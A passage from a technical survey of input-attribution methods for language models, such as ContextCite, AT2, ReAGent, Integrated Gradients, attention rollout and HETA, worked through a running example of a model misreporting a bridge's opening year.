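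Redundancy remains the main weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to break down when many sentences contain the same information. In the ten-copy example, a random mask deletes all ten copies with probability 1/1,024, so there is only about a 3% chance that any of 32 masks does so. If none does, the target's probability never changes and every copy scores zero, as in leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few ablations to check the fitted model's predictions, but the held-out masks would probably not delete all ten copies either, so this check could miss the problem.

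ContextCite's scores are also less accurate for single words. In a test on short passages about topics such as football games, they predicted the effects of deletion less well than they did for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many words at once and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

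ContextCite starts from nothing for each response, so the thousandth costs as much as the first. AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, moves most of the work into a training stage that happens once per model. It relies on attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Averaging these weights over all heads is an unreliable guide to influence, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues observed that some heads focus on the relevant text while others focus on text that seems unrelated. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head:

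$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i).$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $s_i$, summed over the source tokens and averaged over the target tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every input.

Suppose a model has two heads. While it writes "1947", the first head gives 0.1 of its attention to the opening sentence and 0.6 to the repairs sentence, and the second gives them 0.7 and 0.1. The plain averages are 0.40 and 0.35, so the opening sentence ranks first. If the learned coefficients for the two heads are 1 and 0.1, the scores become 0.17 and 0.61, and the repairs sentence ranks first.

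AT2 is trained on ablations. For each of 2,000 example responses, Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew 32 random masks and recorded the log-odds of a sentence from the response under each one. AT2 predicts the result of a mask by adding up the scores of the sources that the mask keeps. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximise the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the recorded log-odds. Because multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant does not change the correlation, AT2's scores show which sources matter more than others but, unlike ContextCite's weights, do not estimate how far the log-odds would fall if a source were removed.

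Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite with 32 ablations would use on 2,000 responses. AT2 therefore needs less compute overall for anyone who has to explain more than 2,000 responses. After training, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite on six datasets and three models, including a reasoning model whose written thoughts served as sources. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite did with a substantial number of ablations, and it beat both gradients and averaged attention. It did nearly as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task itself, so users may not need new training data for every application, although they do need to retrain it for every model.

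The researchers also used the scores to remove irrelevant passages from prompts in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and had the model answer again. Using AT2's scores improved the answers more than using ContextCite's scores from 32 ablations. AT2 had an advantage because it had trained on HotpotQA examples for this test.

AT2 is trained on the same random deletions that ContextCite uses, so both methods rarely detect the influence of information that appears many times in a context. AT2 also scores each source by a weighted sum of attention, so it can only detect influences that appear consistently in the attention weights.

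### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deletion can change more than the analyst intends. Deleting the first sentence of the bridge prompt leaves "It closed for repairs in 1947", where "It" no longer refers to anything. Part of the measured effect on "opened" may therefore come from losing the mention of the bridge rather than the year. The ContextCite paper gives a subtler example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The text still reads naturally, but the last sentence has changed meaning even though the analyst didn't edit it.

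Deleting single words disrupts the text more. Removing "closed" from "It closed for repairs in 1947" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and a model may respond to the broken grammar as much as to the missing word. AT2 instead hides a source's tokens from every attention head. This leaves the other tokens in place, but the model still processes an incomplete sentence. HETA includes a masking term with the same problem.

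Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words with plausible alternatives. The alternatives come from RoBERTa, a separate language model trained to fill in missing words. To explain one target token, ReAGent gives every earlier token a random starting score and then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the target's probability.
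3. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running score of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from the score of every other token.
4. Apply softmax to the running scores, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

If a round lowers the probability of "1947" from 0.665 to 0.065, $\Delta p$ is 0.6 and each replaced token's score rises by 1.39. A fall of 0.02 adds only 0.04. A single round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens caused the fall, but a token that matters will be among them whenever the fall is large, so over many rounds its score will rise above the others.

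ReAGent stops when the model can still predict the target without the tokens that seem unimportant. It replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens, and if the target is still among the model's three most likely next tokens, it returns the current scores. ReAGent runs this check before the first round, so if a target is easy to predict from almost any context, the method may return the random starting scores.

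Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods, including attention, Integrated Gradients and LIME, on three text-generation datasets and six models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They report that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than the other methods on versions of Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which mask tokens at random according to their attribution scores. Two other ways of choosing replacement words performed poorly, so the quality of the replacements evidently matters.

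Replacing "1947" with "1952" shows how much the model relied on that particular year, rather than on having a year there at all, which is probably the more useful measure for the editor. The softmax step is less helpful because it removes the signs of the scores. The opening sentence of the bridge prompt made the wrong date less likely, but ReAGent could only show its words as unimportant.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take replacement to its logical end and average over every token in the vocabulary. Their score for the prompt token at position $\mu$ is

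$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to t})\, B(t)},$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_{\mu \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at position $\mu$. The weight $B(t)$ is the probability that $t$ belongs there, given the rest of the prompt. Language models only predict forwards, so they do not supply this number directly. Bayes' rule provides it: $B(t)$ is proportional to the probability of $t$ after the words before it, multiplied by the probability of the remaining prompt once $t$ is in place. No second model is necessary, and there are no settings to choose.

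Suppose the year in the repairs sentence could be "1947", "1950" or "1962", with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The false summary has a probability of 0.30 if the year is "1947" and 0.01 otherwise. Its weighted average probability is 0.068, so the score is log(0.30/0.068) = 1.48. If the rest of the prompt made "1947" certain, for example by repeating it, the weight on "1947" would be 1 and the score would be zero. The method therefore treats redundant tokens as leave-one-out does.

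A negative score means that the model would have assigned its own response a higher probability, on average, with a different token in that position. Negative scores can expose problems with a prompt. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a prompt that began with the label "Passage", and the second half of that word received a negative score because the response was more probable with the ending of "Sentence" in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" made a rambling answer more coherent, as did the accidental hybrid "Passentence".

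The obstacle is the amount of computation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the full calculation for a 40-token prompt involves about two million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens but have not yet tested this. They compared the score with ReAGent, LIME, single-token occlusion and two gradient methods on six models, and in most cases it did better than the others or came close. The comparison used only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a ranking. They see the method partly as a reference for choosing the settings of methods that need less computation.

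### Fewer and cheaper passes

Other work keeps leave-one-out or a close relative and looks for ways to compute it faster. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine four techniques:

- **Caching.** The model's internal calculations for the text before a deleted sentence are the same as before, so the software stores and reuses them. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made the process about 1.6 times as fast.
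- **Hierarchical search.** The software first deletes whole paragraphs, keeps only those with the highest scores, and then deletes single sentences from the shortened text.
- **A proxy model.** A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's response.
- **Pruning.** The small model discards the sentences that look unimportant, and the large model scores the rest.

For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, plain sentence-level leave-one-out needs 101 passes over the full document. A hierarchical search that keeps two paragraphs needs 11 passes over the full document and 21 over those two paragraphs, which are a fifth of the text.

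The proxy step depends on small and large models using a context in similar ways. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 and 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Together, the techniques can make attribution more than 300 times as fast. Explaining a response then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

Liu and colleagues also found AttriBoT more accurate than ContextCite for the same amount of computing, but they measured accuracy by agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores. ContextCite is not designed to reproduce these scores, and its scores should differ from them when parts of the input are redundant. The result therefore shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out efficiently, but not that it explains responses better than ContextCite.

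Their data offer some evidence on how common redundancy is. The effect of deleting a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one by one. If paragraphs often repeated their key facts, deleting the whole paragraph would have done much more damage than that sum suggests. So redundancy within paragraphs appears rare in HotpotQA, whose contexts are collections of short encyclopedia passages. This comparison doesn't test for redundancy between paragraphs, however. If two retrieved news stories report the same fact, a hierarchical search may discard both in its first stage.

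MExGen, from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also searches from coarse to fine, but its sources can shrink from paragraphs to sentences, phrases and single words. At each level it splits only the few highest-scoring units. It might therefore give one score to an unimportant sentence and a separate score to each word of the sentence that contains the answer. It can score the units from generated text alone, without the model's probabilities.

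The user can choose how MExGen computes scores at each level. The options include leave-one-out, a local version of the Shapley value, and C-LIME, which fits a linear model as ContextCite does. ContextCite deletes about half the sentences at a time, while C-LIME deletes only a few units and uses perhaps five or ten ablations per unit. C-LIME's altered texts therefore stay close to the original input and better represent the situation under study. But if C-LIME deletes at most three units at a time, it cannot detect the influence of a fact that appears in four.

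In tests on summarisation and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked text and measured how much the output changed. With Llama-3-8B on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, C-LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based tool, scored 38.5. MExGen's versions did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the better of the other two versions, which again suggests that redundancy rarely makes much difference to the results on standard datasets.

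The MExGen paper also compared its method with asking language models to rank the parts of the input by importance to their own output. MExGen's rankings were more faithful than the models' own, but the gap depended on the model. On a text-only score, MExGen's C-LIME variant led by 3.0 points on both summarisation datasets for the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, it led by 2.2 and 0.6 points. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

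### TokenShapley

Xiao and colleagues make exact Shapley values feasible by computing them for a simpler predictor. Their method, TokenShapley, stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a response token, it embeds the words before that token and finds the most similar stored entries, which vote on the next token. A set of context tokens has a value of 1 if the vote produces the response token and 0 otherwise. Because this predictor is so simple, an efficient counting procedure can replace the sum over all subsets. In the experiments, only the nearest entry votes, and computing time grows linearly with context length.

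For the token "1947" in the false summary, the nearest entry might be the "1947" that follows "It closed for repairs in", and that token would get full credit. If a second sentence ended with the same year and was also a near match, the two would share the credit, as they should under Shapley values.

The values are exact for the lookup procedure, but nothing guarantees that the language model works in the same way. TokenShapley never removes anything from the model's input. The results reflect this. On QuoteSum, where people have marked the passage that supports each short answer, it identified the right passage for 92.5% of Llama-3-8B's examples, against 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the log-probability of the summary:

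| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 ablations | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 8 ablations | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Comparison of internal vectors | 0.72 | 0.30 |

TokenShapley is good at finding text that matches an answer, which mostly shows that the attribution is plausible, but ContextCite with enough ablations is better at finding text the model depended on.

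### Cost, detail and access

The methods differ widely in what they require. In the table, a pass is one run of the model under study over an input and its response.

| Method | Passes | Finest sources tested | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | one per source, plus one | any | probability of a given text |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 per response, shared by all its statements | words | probability of a given text |
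| AT2 | less than one, after about 64,000 for training | tokens | attention weights, and probabilities for training |
| ReAGent | about two per round, for each target token | tokens | next-token probabilities |
| Probabilistic attribution | one per vocabulary entry, for each prompt token | tokens | all next-token probabilities |
| AttriBoT | up to one per source, many of them on shorter text or a smaller model | sentences | probability of a given text, and stored calculations for caching |
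| MExGen | proportional to the number of units at each level | words | generated text is enough |
| TokenShapley | no ablations | tokens | embeddings of the context and response |

The choice of method often depends first on the editor's access to the model, and only then on accuracy. If the model is a commercial service that returns only text, MExGen is the only method in the table that can test it directly by ablation. If the developer has released a smaller model of the same family, the editor can instead use AttriBoT's proxy step, in which the smaller model scores the large one's response. The scores then describe how the small model uses the prompt, and the editor has to assume that the large one uses it in the same way.

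## Gradients, attention and relevance propagation

The methods in this section leave the text unchanged and calculate scores from values inside the model, such as its derivatives, attention weights and hidden vectors. They are usually much faster than ablation methods, which alter the text and run the model again. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Reading attention weights took 0.31 seconds per review, and input times gradient took 0.63. ReAGent, which replaces words and reruns the model, took 17.5 seconds. The faster methods all depend on an assumption about how the internal values relate to the output, and that assumption can be wrong.

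### From the plain gradient to Integrated Gradients

Let $f$ be the target's score, such as the log-probability of "1947", and let $x_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$. The plain gradient method scores each token by the length of the gradient vector $\nabla_{x_i} f$. This length measures how sensitive $f$ is to small changes in the embedding, but not whether the token raises or lowers $f$.

Input times gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the results:

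$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f.$$

This score is signed, and if $f$ were linear, it would equal the exact drop in the target's score when the token's embedding is set to zero. Language models are far from linear, and even for a simple product, the inputs' scores can fail to add up to the total change in $f$. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs go from 0 to 1. At (1, 1) both derivatives are 1, so each input gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, but $f$ has only risen from 0 to 1.

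Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the way from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where both derivatives equal $\alpha$. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the path, so each input gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the actual change of 1. This property, called completeness, always holds for smooth functions.

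Software approximates the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. If the sum uses the gradient at the end of each step, 20 steps give each input 0.525, for a total of 1.05, and 200 steps give a total of 1.005. The gap between the total and the true change is the completeness residual, and for a smooth function it shrinks as the number of steps grows.

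### Baselines, paths and flat regions

Completeness fixes the total but not how the inputs share it. In the same example, all of these choices give scores that add up to 1:

| Baseline | Path to (1, 1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | straight line | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | raise $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |

A language model has no obvious baseline. Nguyen uses all-zero embeddings. A straight line from this baseline to the embedding of "1947" passes through points that do not correspond to any word, so the gradients along it describe how the model handles inputs it never encounters in use. Nguyen points to two variants, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, that follow other paths and produce different scores.

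Gradients also fail where a function is flat. Pramanik and colleagues use the example

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. At (0, 0) the sum inside is −2, so the output and both derivatives are zero. Yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 lifts the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients does no better if the baseline is (−1, −1), because the whole path to (0, 0) lies in the flat region and both scores are again zero.

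The output is zero at both ends of the path, so Integrated Gradients has no change to explain, and its scores of zero are complete and correct. Pramanik and colleagues present this as a failure, but the scores only seem wrong if the question is what would happen if the inputs grew further. The example is also a weak argument for adding curvature, as HETA does, because the second derivatives at (0, 0) are zero too. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2.1, 0), the path leaves the flat region near its end, and Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full 0.1.

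Flatness is a bigger problem when the function has changed and then levelled off. Suppose two sentences each state the answer, and the score is $x_1 + x_2$ up to a maximum of 1. With both sentences present, the derivatives are zero, so input times gradient assigns zero to both sentences, as leave-one-out does. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each, because the score rises during the first half of the path. Something similar happens whenever a model is nearly certain, because the gradient of the log-probability contains the factor $1 - p_t$, which is 0.001 if the target's probability is 0.999.

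### Expert routing and completeness

Completeness depends on the target's score changing smoothly along the path from the baseline to the real input, but in a mixture-of-experts model the score can jump. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and its choice may change along the path, causing the jump.

Suppose the score rises steadily by 1 along the path and also jumps by 1 halfway, when the router switches, for a total change of 2. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients adds up to 1, however many steps it takes. It misses the jump because a jump has no slope to add.

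Nguyen measured this on OLMoE with 60 questions. When the router chose experts afresh at each step, the median residual was 56% of the score change at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Nguyen then froze the choice, so that every step used the experts the router had picked for the real input. With the choice frozen, the median residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200, and at 200 steps the residual was lower than with fresh choices on 57 of the 60 questions. The code recovered the exact scores on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause. Residuals were also large and erratic on two other mixture-of-experts models, although freezing the choice had a less clear effect.

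Freezing the router means the scores describe a model whose experts are fixed, so a word that matters mainly because it changes which expert is selected gets no credit for that effect.

Scores with a large residual can still be useful. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, without freezing the router, that order did better than random orders for 91% of targets. The size of the residual was only weakly related to how well a ranking performed. Nguyen also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients, can fail to beat random guessing on some tasks, such as finding misleading features that a model relies on. Completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that the right tokens got the credit.

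### Why attention weights mislead

Attention weights alone are not enough for attribution. They specify how much of each position's value vector, the content that a head moves, goes into the head's output, but a position's contribution also depends on the size of that vector. A head can give most of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, and that token then adds little to the output.

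Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. This accounts for the vector's size but not its direction, so a long vector may raise the target's score, raise a rival's score or affect neither. The relevant direction is the gradient of the target's score with respect to the head's output.

Suppose a head is active just before the model writes "1947" in the bridge example. For simplicity, its vectors have two entries. The gradient of the target's logit with respect to the head's output is (2, −1).

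| Source | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × length | Weight × effect on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the text | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| "1931" | 0.3 | (0, 2) | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| "1947" | 0.1 | (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The opening marker ranks first by attention. "1931" ranks first when value lengths are included, although it lowers the target's logit. Only the last column shows that "1947" raises that logit the most.

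The last column still covers only one head in one layer. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "1931" also contains information from the words before it, so attention to that position is not the same as attention to the word. The attention weights of a single layer don't show this mixing, or that information can also reach the target through intermediate positions over several layers.

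### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows these hops by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Each layer also passes every position's own vector straight on, so rollout first averages the attention matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$R = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)} \bar{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \bar{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

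The last row of $R$ gives the share of each input token in the final position. The method assumes that attention weights alone determine how information mixes, ignoring the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. The formula also doesn't include the target, so the map for "1947" would be the same if the target were "1931".

In decoder-only models, credit also drifts towards the start of the text, whatever the start contains. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. In a two-token input, the second token might give 0.6 of its attention to the first in every layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, it takes 0.3 from the first token and keeps 0.7. The first token's share is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two layers and over 99.99% after 32. The same drift affects longer inputs.

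HETA uses a version of rollout that counts only paths ending at the target's position and weights them by the size of the value vectors.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan combine attention with gradients in a method they call Grad-ELLM. For each layer, they compute

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of token $i$'s value vector, $w_c$ is the derivative of the target's logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention block's output, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the token. They then add up the scores over a chosen number of layers.

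If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, this would be the last column of the table above with the negative entry set to zero. "1931" would then look irrelevant, although it worked against the target. But Huang and Chan also change the weights, because softmax makes attention very uneven. They take the raw similarities from which the model computes attention and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. If three tokens have similarities of 5, 4 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, while rescaling gives 1, 0.8 and 0.

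The aim is to reveal tokens that resemble the ones the model attended to and may carry similar information. The drawback is that the middle token now gets 80% of the first token's weight, although the model gave it only about 37%. When Huang and Chan deleted or restored words in order of their scores, Grad-ELLM did better on Llama with the original attention weights. On Mistral, the choice of weights made little difference.

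Grad-ELLM assumes that the logit is approximately a sum of contributions from the attention blocks. The derivation leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which transform each vector between one attention block and the next. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, picking whichever of five settings scored best in their evaluation. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on one of the two faithfulness metrics they propose, but this selection probably helped, especially on Mistral, where it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. Grad-ELLM has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.32 seconds per review, hardly longer than reading off the attention weights.

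### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation splits the target's logit among the input tokens by working backwards one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_{ij}$ and adds up the results, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the credit, or relevance, already assigned to output $j$. If two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to an output whose relevance is 3, they get 2 and 1. The rule preserves total relevance, so the final scores add up to the logit. It becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 to an output of 1 would turn a relevance of 1 into scores of 10 and −9.

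Transformers complicate attribution because an attention block multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. One solution is to treat the attention weights as constants, which gives all the credit to the content that a head moves. Words that determined where the head attended then get no credit for that effect. In the bridge example, "opened" in the unfinished summary may have directed a head towards a year in the prompt, and the attribution would miss this.

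The alternative is to divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For $f = x_1 x_2$, this gives 0.5 and 0.5, the same as Integrated Gradients, but takes only one backward pass. The softmax that produces the attention weights still needs its own rule, and researchers use a linear approximation that is accurate only near the actual input.

### Layer-wise target propagation

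*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) carries the target itself backwards instead of a quantity of relevance. The same four researchers also published the method as *Dual Path Attribution*, and the two abstracts are nearly identical apart from the method's name.

The starting point is the target's row of the unembedding matrix. Its dot product with the final vector is the target's logit. The method converts this row, layer by layer, into an equivalent vector for earlier stages of the network:

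$$t_{\text{mid}} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{ff}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{att}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}\big).$$

The functions $g_{\text{ff}}$ and $g_{\text{att}}$ are linear approximations of the feed-forward and attention blocks, run in reverse. At the bottom of the network, the score of token $i$ is the dot product of its embedding with the converted target at its position, $x_i \cdot t_i^{(0)}$.

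For example, suppose a head swaps the two entries of a token's vector and multiplies them by an attention weight of 0.5, and the target's row is (1, 2). A token with the vector (4, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and its dot product with the target is 4.5. Applying the same operation to the target instead gives (1, 0.5), whose dot product with the original (4, 1) is also 4.5. The backward version converts the target once and uses the result for every token, while the forward version has to convert each token separately.

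Where the model multiplies two quantities, Jantsch and colleagues distinguish a content path, the information that moves through the network, from a control path, the attention weights and gates that regulate it. By default, each path gets half the credit. On IMDb film reviews, using both paths scored 38.3 on the combined measure described below, compared with 27.4 for content alone and 6.5 for control alone.

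### Results of the masking tests

Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the average probability as the highest-ranked tokens are zeroed out, so lower is better. Recovery is the average probability when only the highest-ranked tokens remain, so higher is better. The table gives recovery minus disruption for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions from a paragraph (SQuAD) and classifying film reviews (IMDb).

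| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The low scores for plain gradients and rollout fit the weaknesses described above. Average attention did surprisingly well, beating Integrated Gradients on all three tasks and coming close to target propagation on SQuAD. When the answer is in one short passage, the tokens the model attends to are often the ones needed to answer. Attention did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

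The IMDb figure of 30.2 is lower than the 38.3 for the same default setting in the test of the two paths. Comparisons within each test are still informative, but the gap suggests that the scores depend heavily on details of the set-up.

Target propagation was less faithful than another method in some tests, so the paper's captions overstate its results by calling it consistently the most faithful. On IMDb with Llama-2-7B, average attention scored 31.9 and target propagation 26.3. On Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, DePass, a method that carries each token's contribution forwards, scored 20.5 and target propagation 15.8. Target propagation has a clearer advantage in speed over methods that treat each source separately. It took 129 seconds on SQuAD, while DePass took about an hour and a half.

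All of these tests concern correct answers. For Known 1000, Jantsch and colleagues kept only the facts that the model completed correctly, so the results do not show how well the method would trace a false date.

The method's linear approximations also ignore some interactions between inputs, and its approximation of softmax breaks completeness. On 200 facts, its normalised completeness residual averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for input times gradient, where zero would be perfect. The method also explains the target's logit rather than its probability, so it misses sources that make the target more likely by lowering the logits of its rivals. For example, a phrase in the prompt that made "1947" more likely only by lowering the logit of "1931" would get no credit.

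### Token Distribution Dynamics

The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix to turn any hidden vector, not just the final one, into a distribution over the vocabulary. Token Distribution Dynamics, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses these distributions to score the input. It measures how the target's probability, compared with that of an alternative token, changes from one position to the next, and attributes each change to the token at that position.

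Suppose the target is "1947" and the alternative is "1931". If the target's probability minus the alternative's rises from −0.10 at one position to 0.25 at the next, the token at the second position gets the difference, 0.35. The method assumes that a distribution read partway through the prompt indicates what that part of the prompt contributes to the answer.

This assumption is doubtful because the vector at each position is mainly used to predict the next word. After "The bridge opened in", the distribution may favour "1931" because that word comes next in the prompt, whether or not it affects the summary. Pramanik and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that the method mistakes correlation for causation. They add that its scores, like contrastive scores, depend strongly on which alternative the analyst chooses.

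### Attention Bias Optimization

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how changing a model's attention affects its answer. They gave the model a long text containing three contradictory passwords, and it tended to answer with the first. They then added a positive bias to the attention scores of the second password before the softmax. As the bias grew, the probability of that password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched to it.

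Attention Bias Optimization turns this into an attribution method. It gives each input token a bias $\alpha_i$, which applies to every head in every layer, and adjusts the biases to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(y_{\text{target}} \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i).$$

The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so the second term penalises high biases, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty is 0.88 for a bias of 2 and 0.02 for a bias of −4. Tokens that do not make the target more likely therefore end up with low biases, and the learned biases serve as the attribution scores.

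A bias shifts attention without removing any text, which avoids the broken sentences that deletion can produce. If a head divides its attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three tokens, a bias of 1 on the last token changes the shares to 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text and measured how much of the total score fell on the relevant parts, which were the instructions, the password sentence and the question. With Llama-2-7B and about 4,000 tokens of text, the share was 18.8% for Attention Bias Optimization, 6.6% for AT2 and 3.4% for Token Distribution Dynamics, compared with 1.9% if all tokens had equal scores.

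The method assumes that if more attention to a token makes the target more likely, the token was already important to the target. The experiment with three passwords shows why this may not hold. The second password had little influence on the original answer but became influential when the researchers increased the attention it received. If the bridge prompt contained another mention of 1947 that had no influence on the model's output, the optimisation could still give that mention a high score. The scores therefore indicate which tokens could have supported the target, whether or not they did.

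This is less of a drawback for someone who wants to correct an error. In one arithmetic problem, 20% of the students in a dance class took contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students took jazz, and the rest took hip-hop. The model overlooked "remaining" and answered that 55% took hip-hop. With extra attention on that word, it gave the correct answer of 60%. Zhang and colleagues tried the same on 50 problems that the model had misread, and 45 of the answers became correct. But they picked the overlooked words by hand, so this test does not show that the optimisation would have found them.

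The optimisation also has to run separately for each example, which takes time, and Zhang and colleagues report that its results can vary between runs.

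## HETA: combining attention flow, curvature and masking

Attention weights, derivatives and masking each miss some kinds of influence, and a method that uses all of them might miss less. Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which Pramanik and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines the three into one score for each token that comes before the target. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues had already described the same formula, under the name HEAT, in a workshop paper, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*

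For a target token $x_T$ and an earlier token $x_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, I_i\big).$$

The gate $M_T[i]$ is token $i$'s share of the attention flow that reaches the target's position. $S_i$ measures how strongly the target's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the experiments.

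To work through the formula, suppose the input has three tokens, "1931", "1947" and "in", and the model then writes "1947". All the numbers below are made up.

### Attention flow that ends at the target

The model makes its prediction at the last position, which holds "in", so HETA runs attention rollout backwards from there. Take a model with two layers and one head in each. After averaging with the identity matrix, the last position takes 0.1 of its second-layer vector from "1931", 0.3 from "1947" and 0.6 from itself. In the first layer it took 0.05, 0.2 and 0.75 from the same three positions, while the position of "1947" took 0.4 from "1931" and kept 0.6. Adding up the paths gives each token's share:

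- "1931": 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.25
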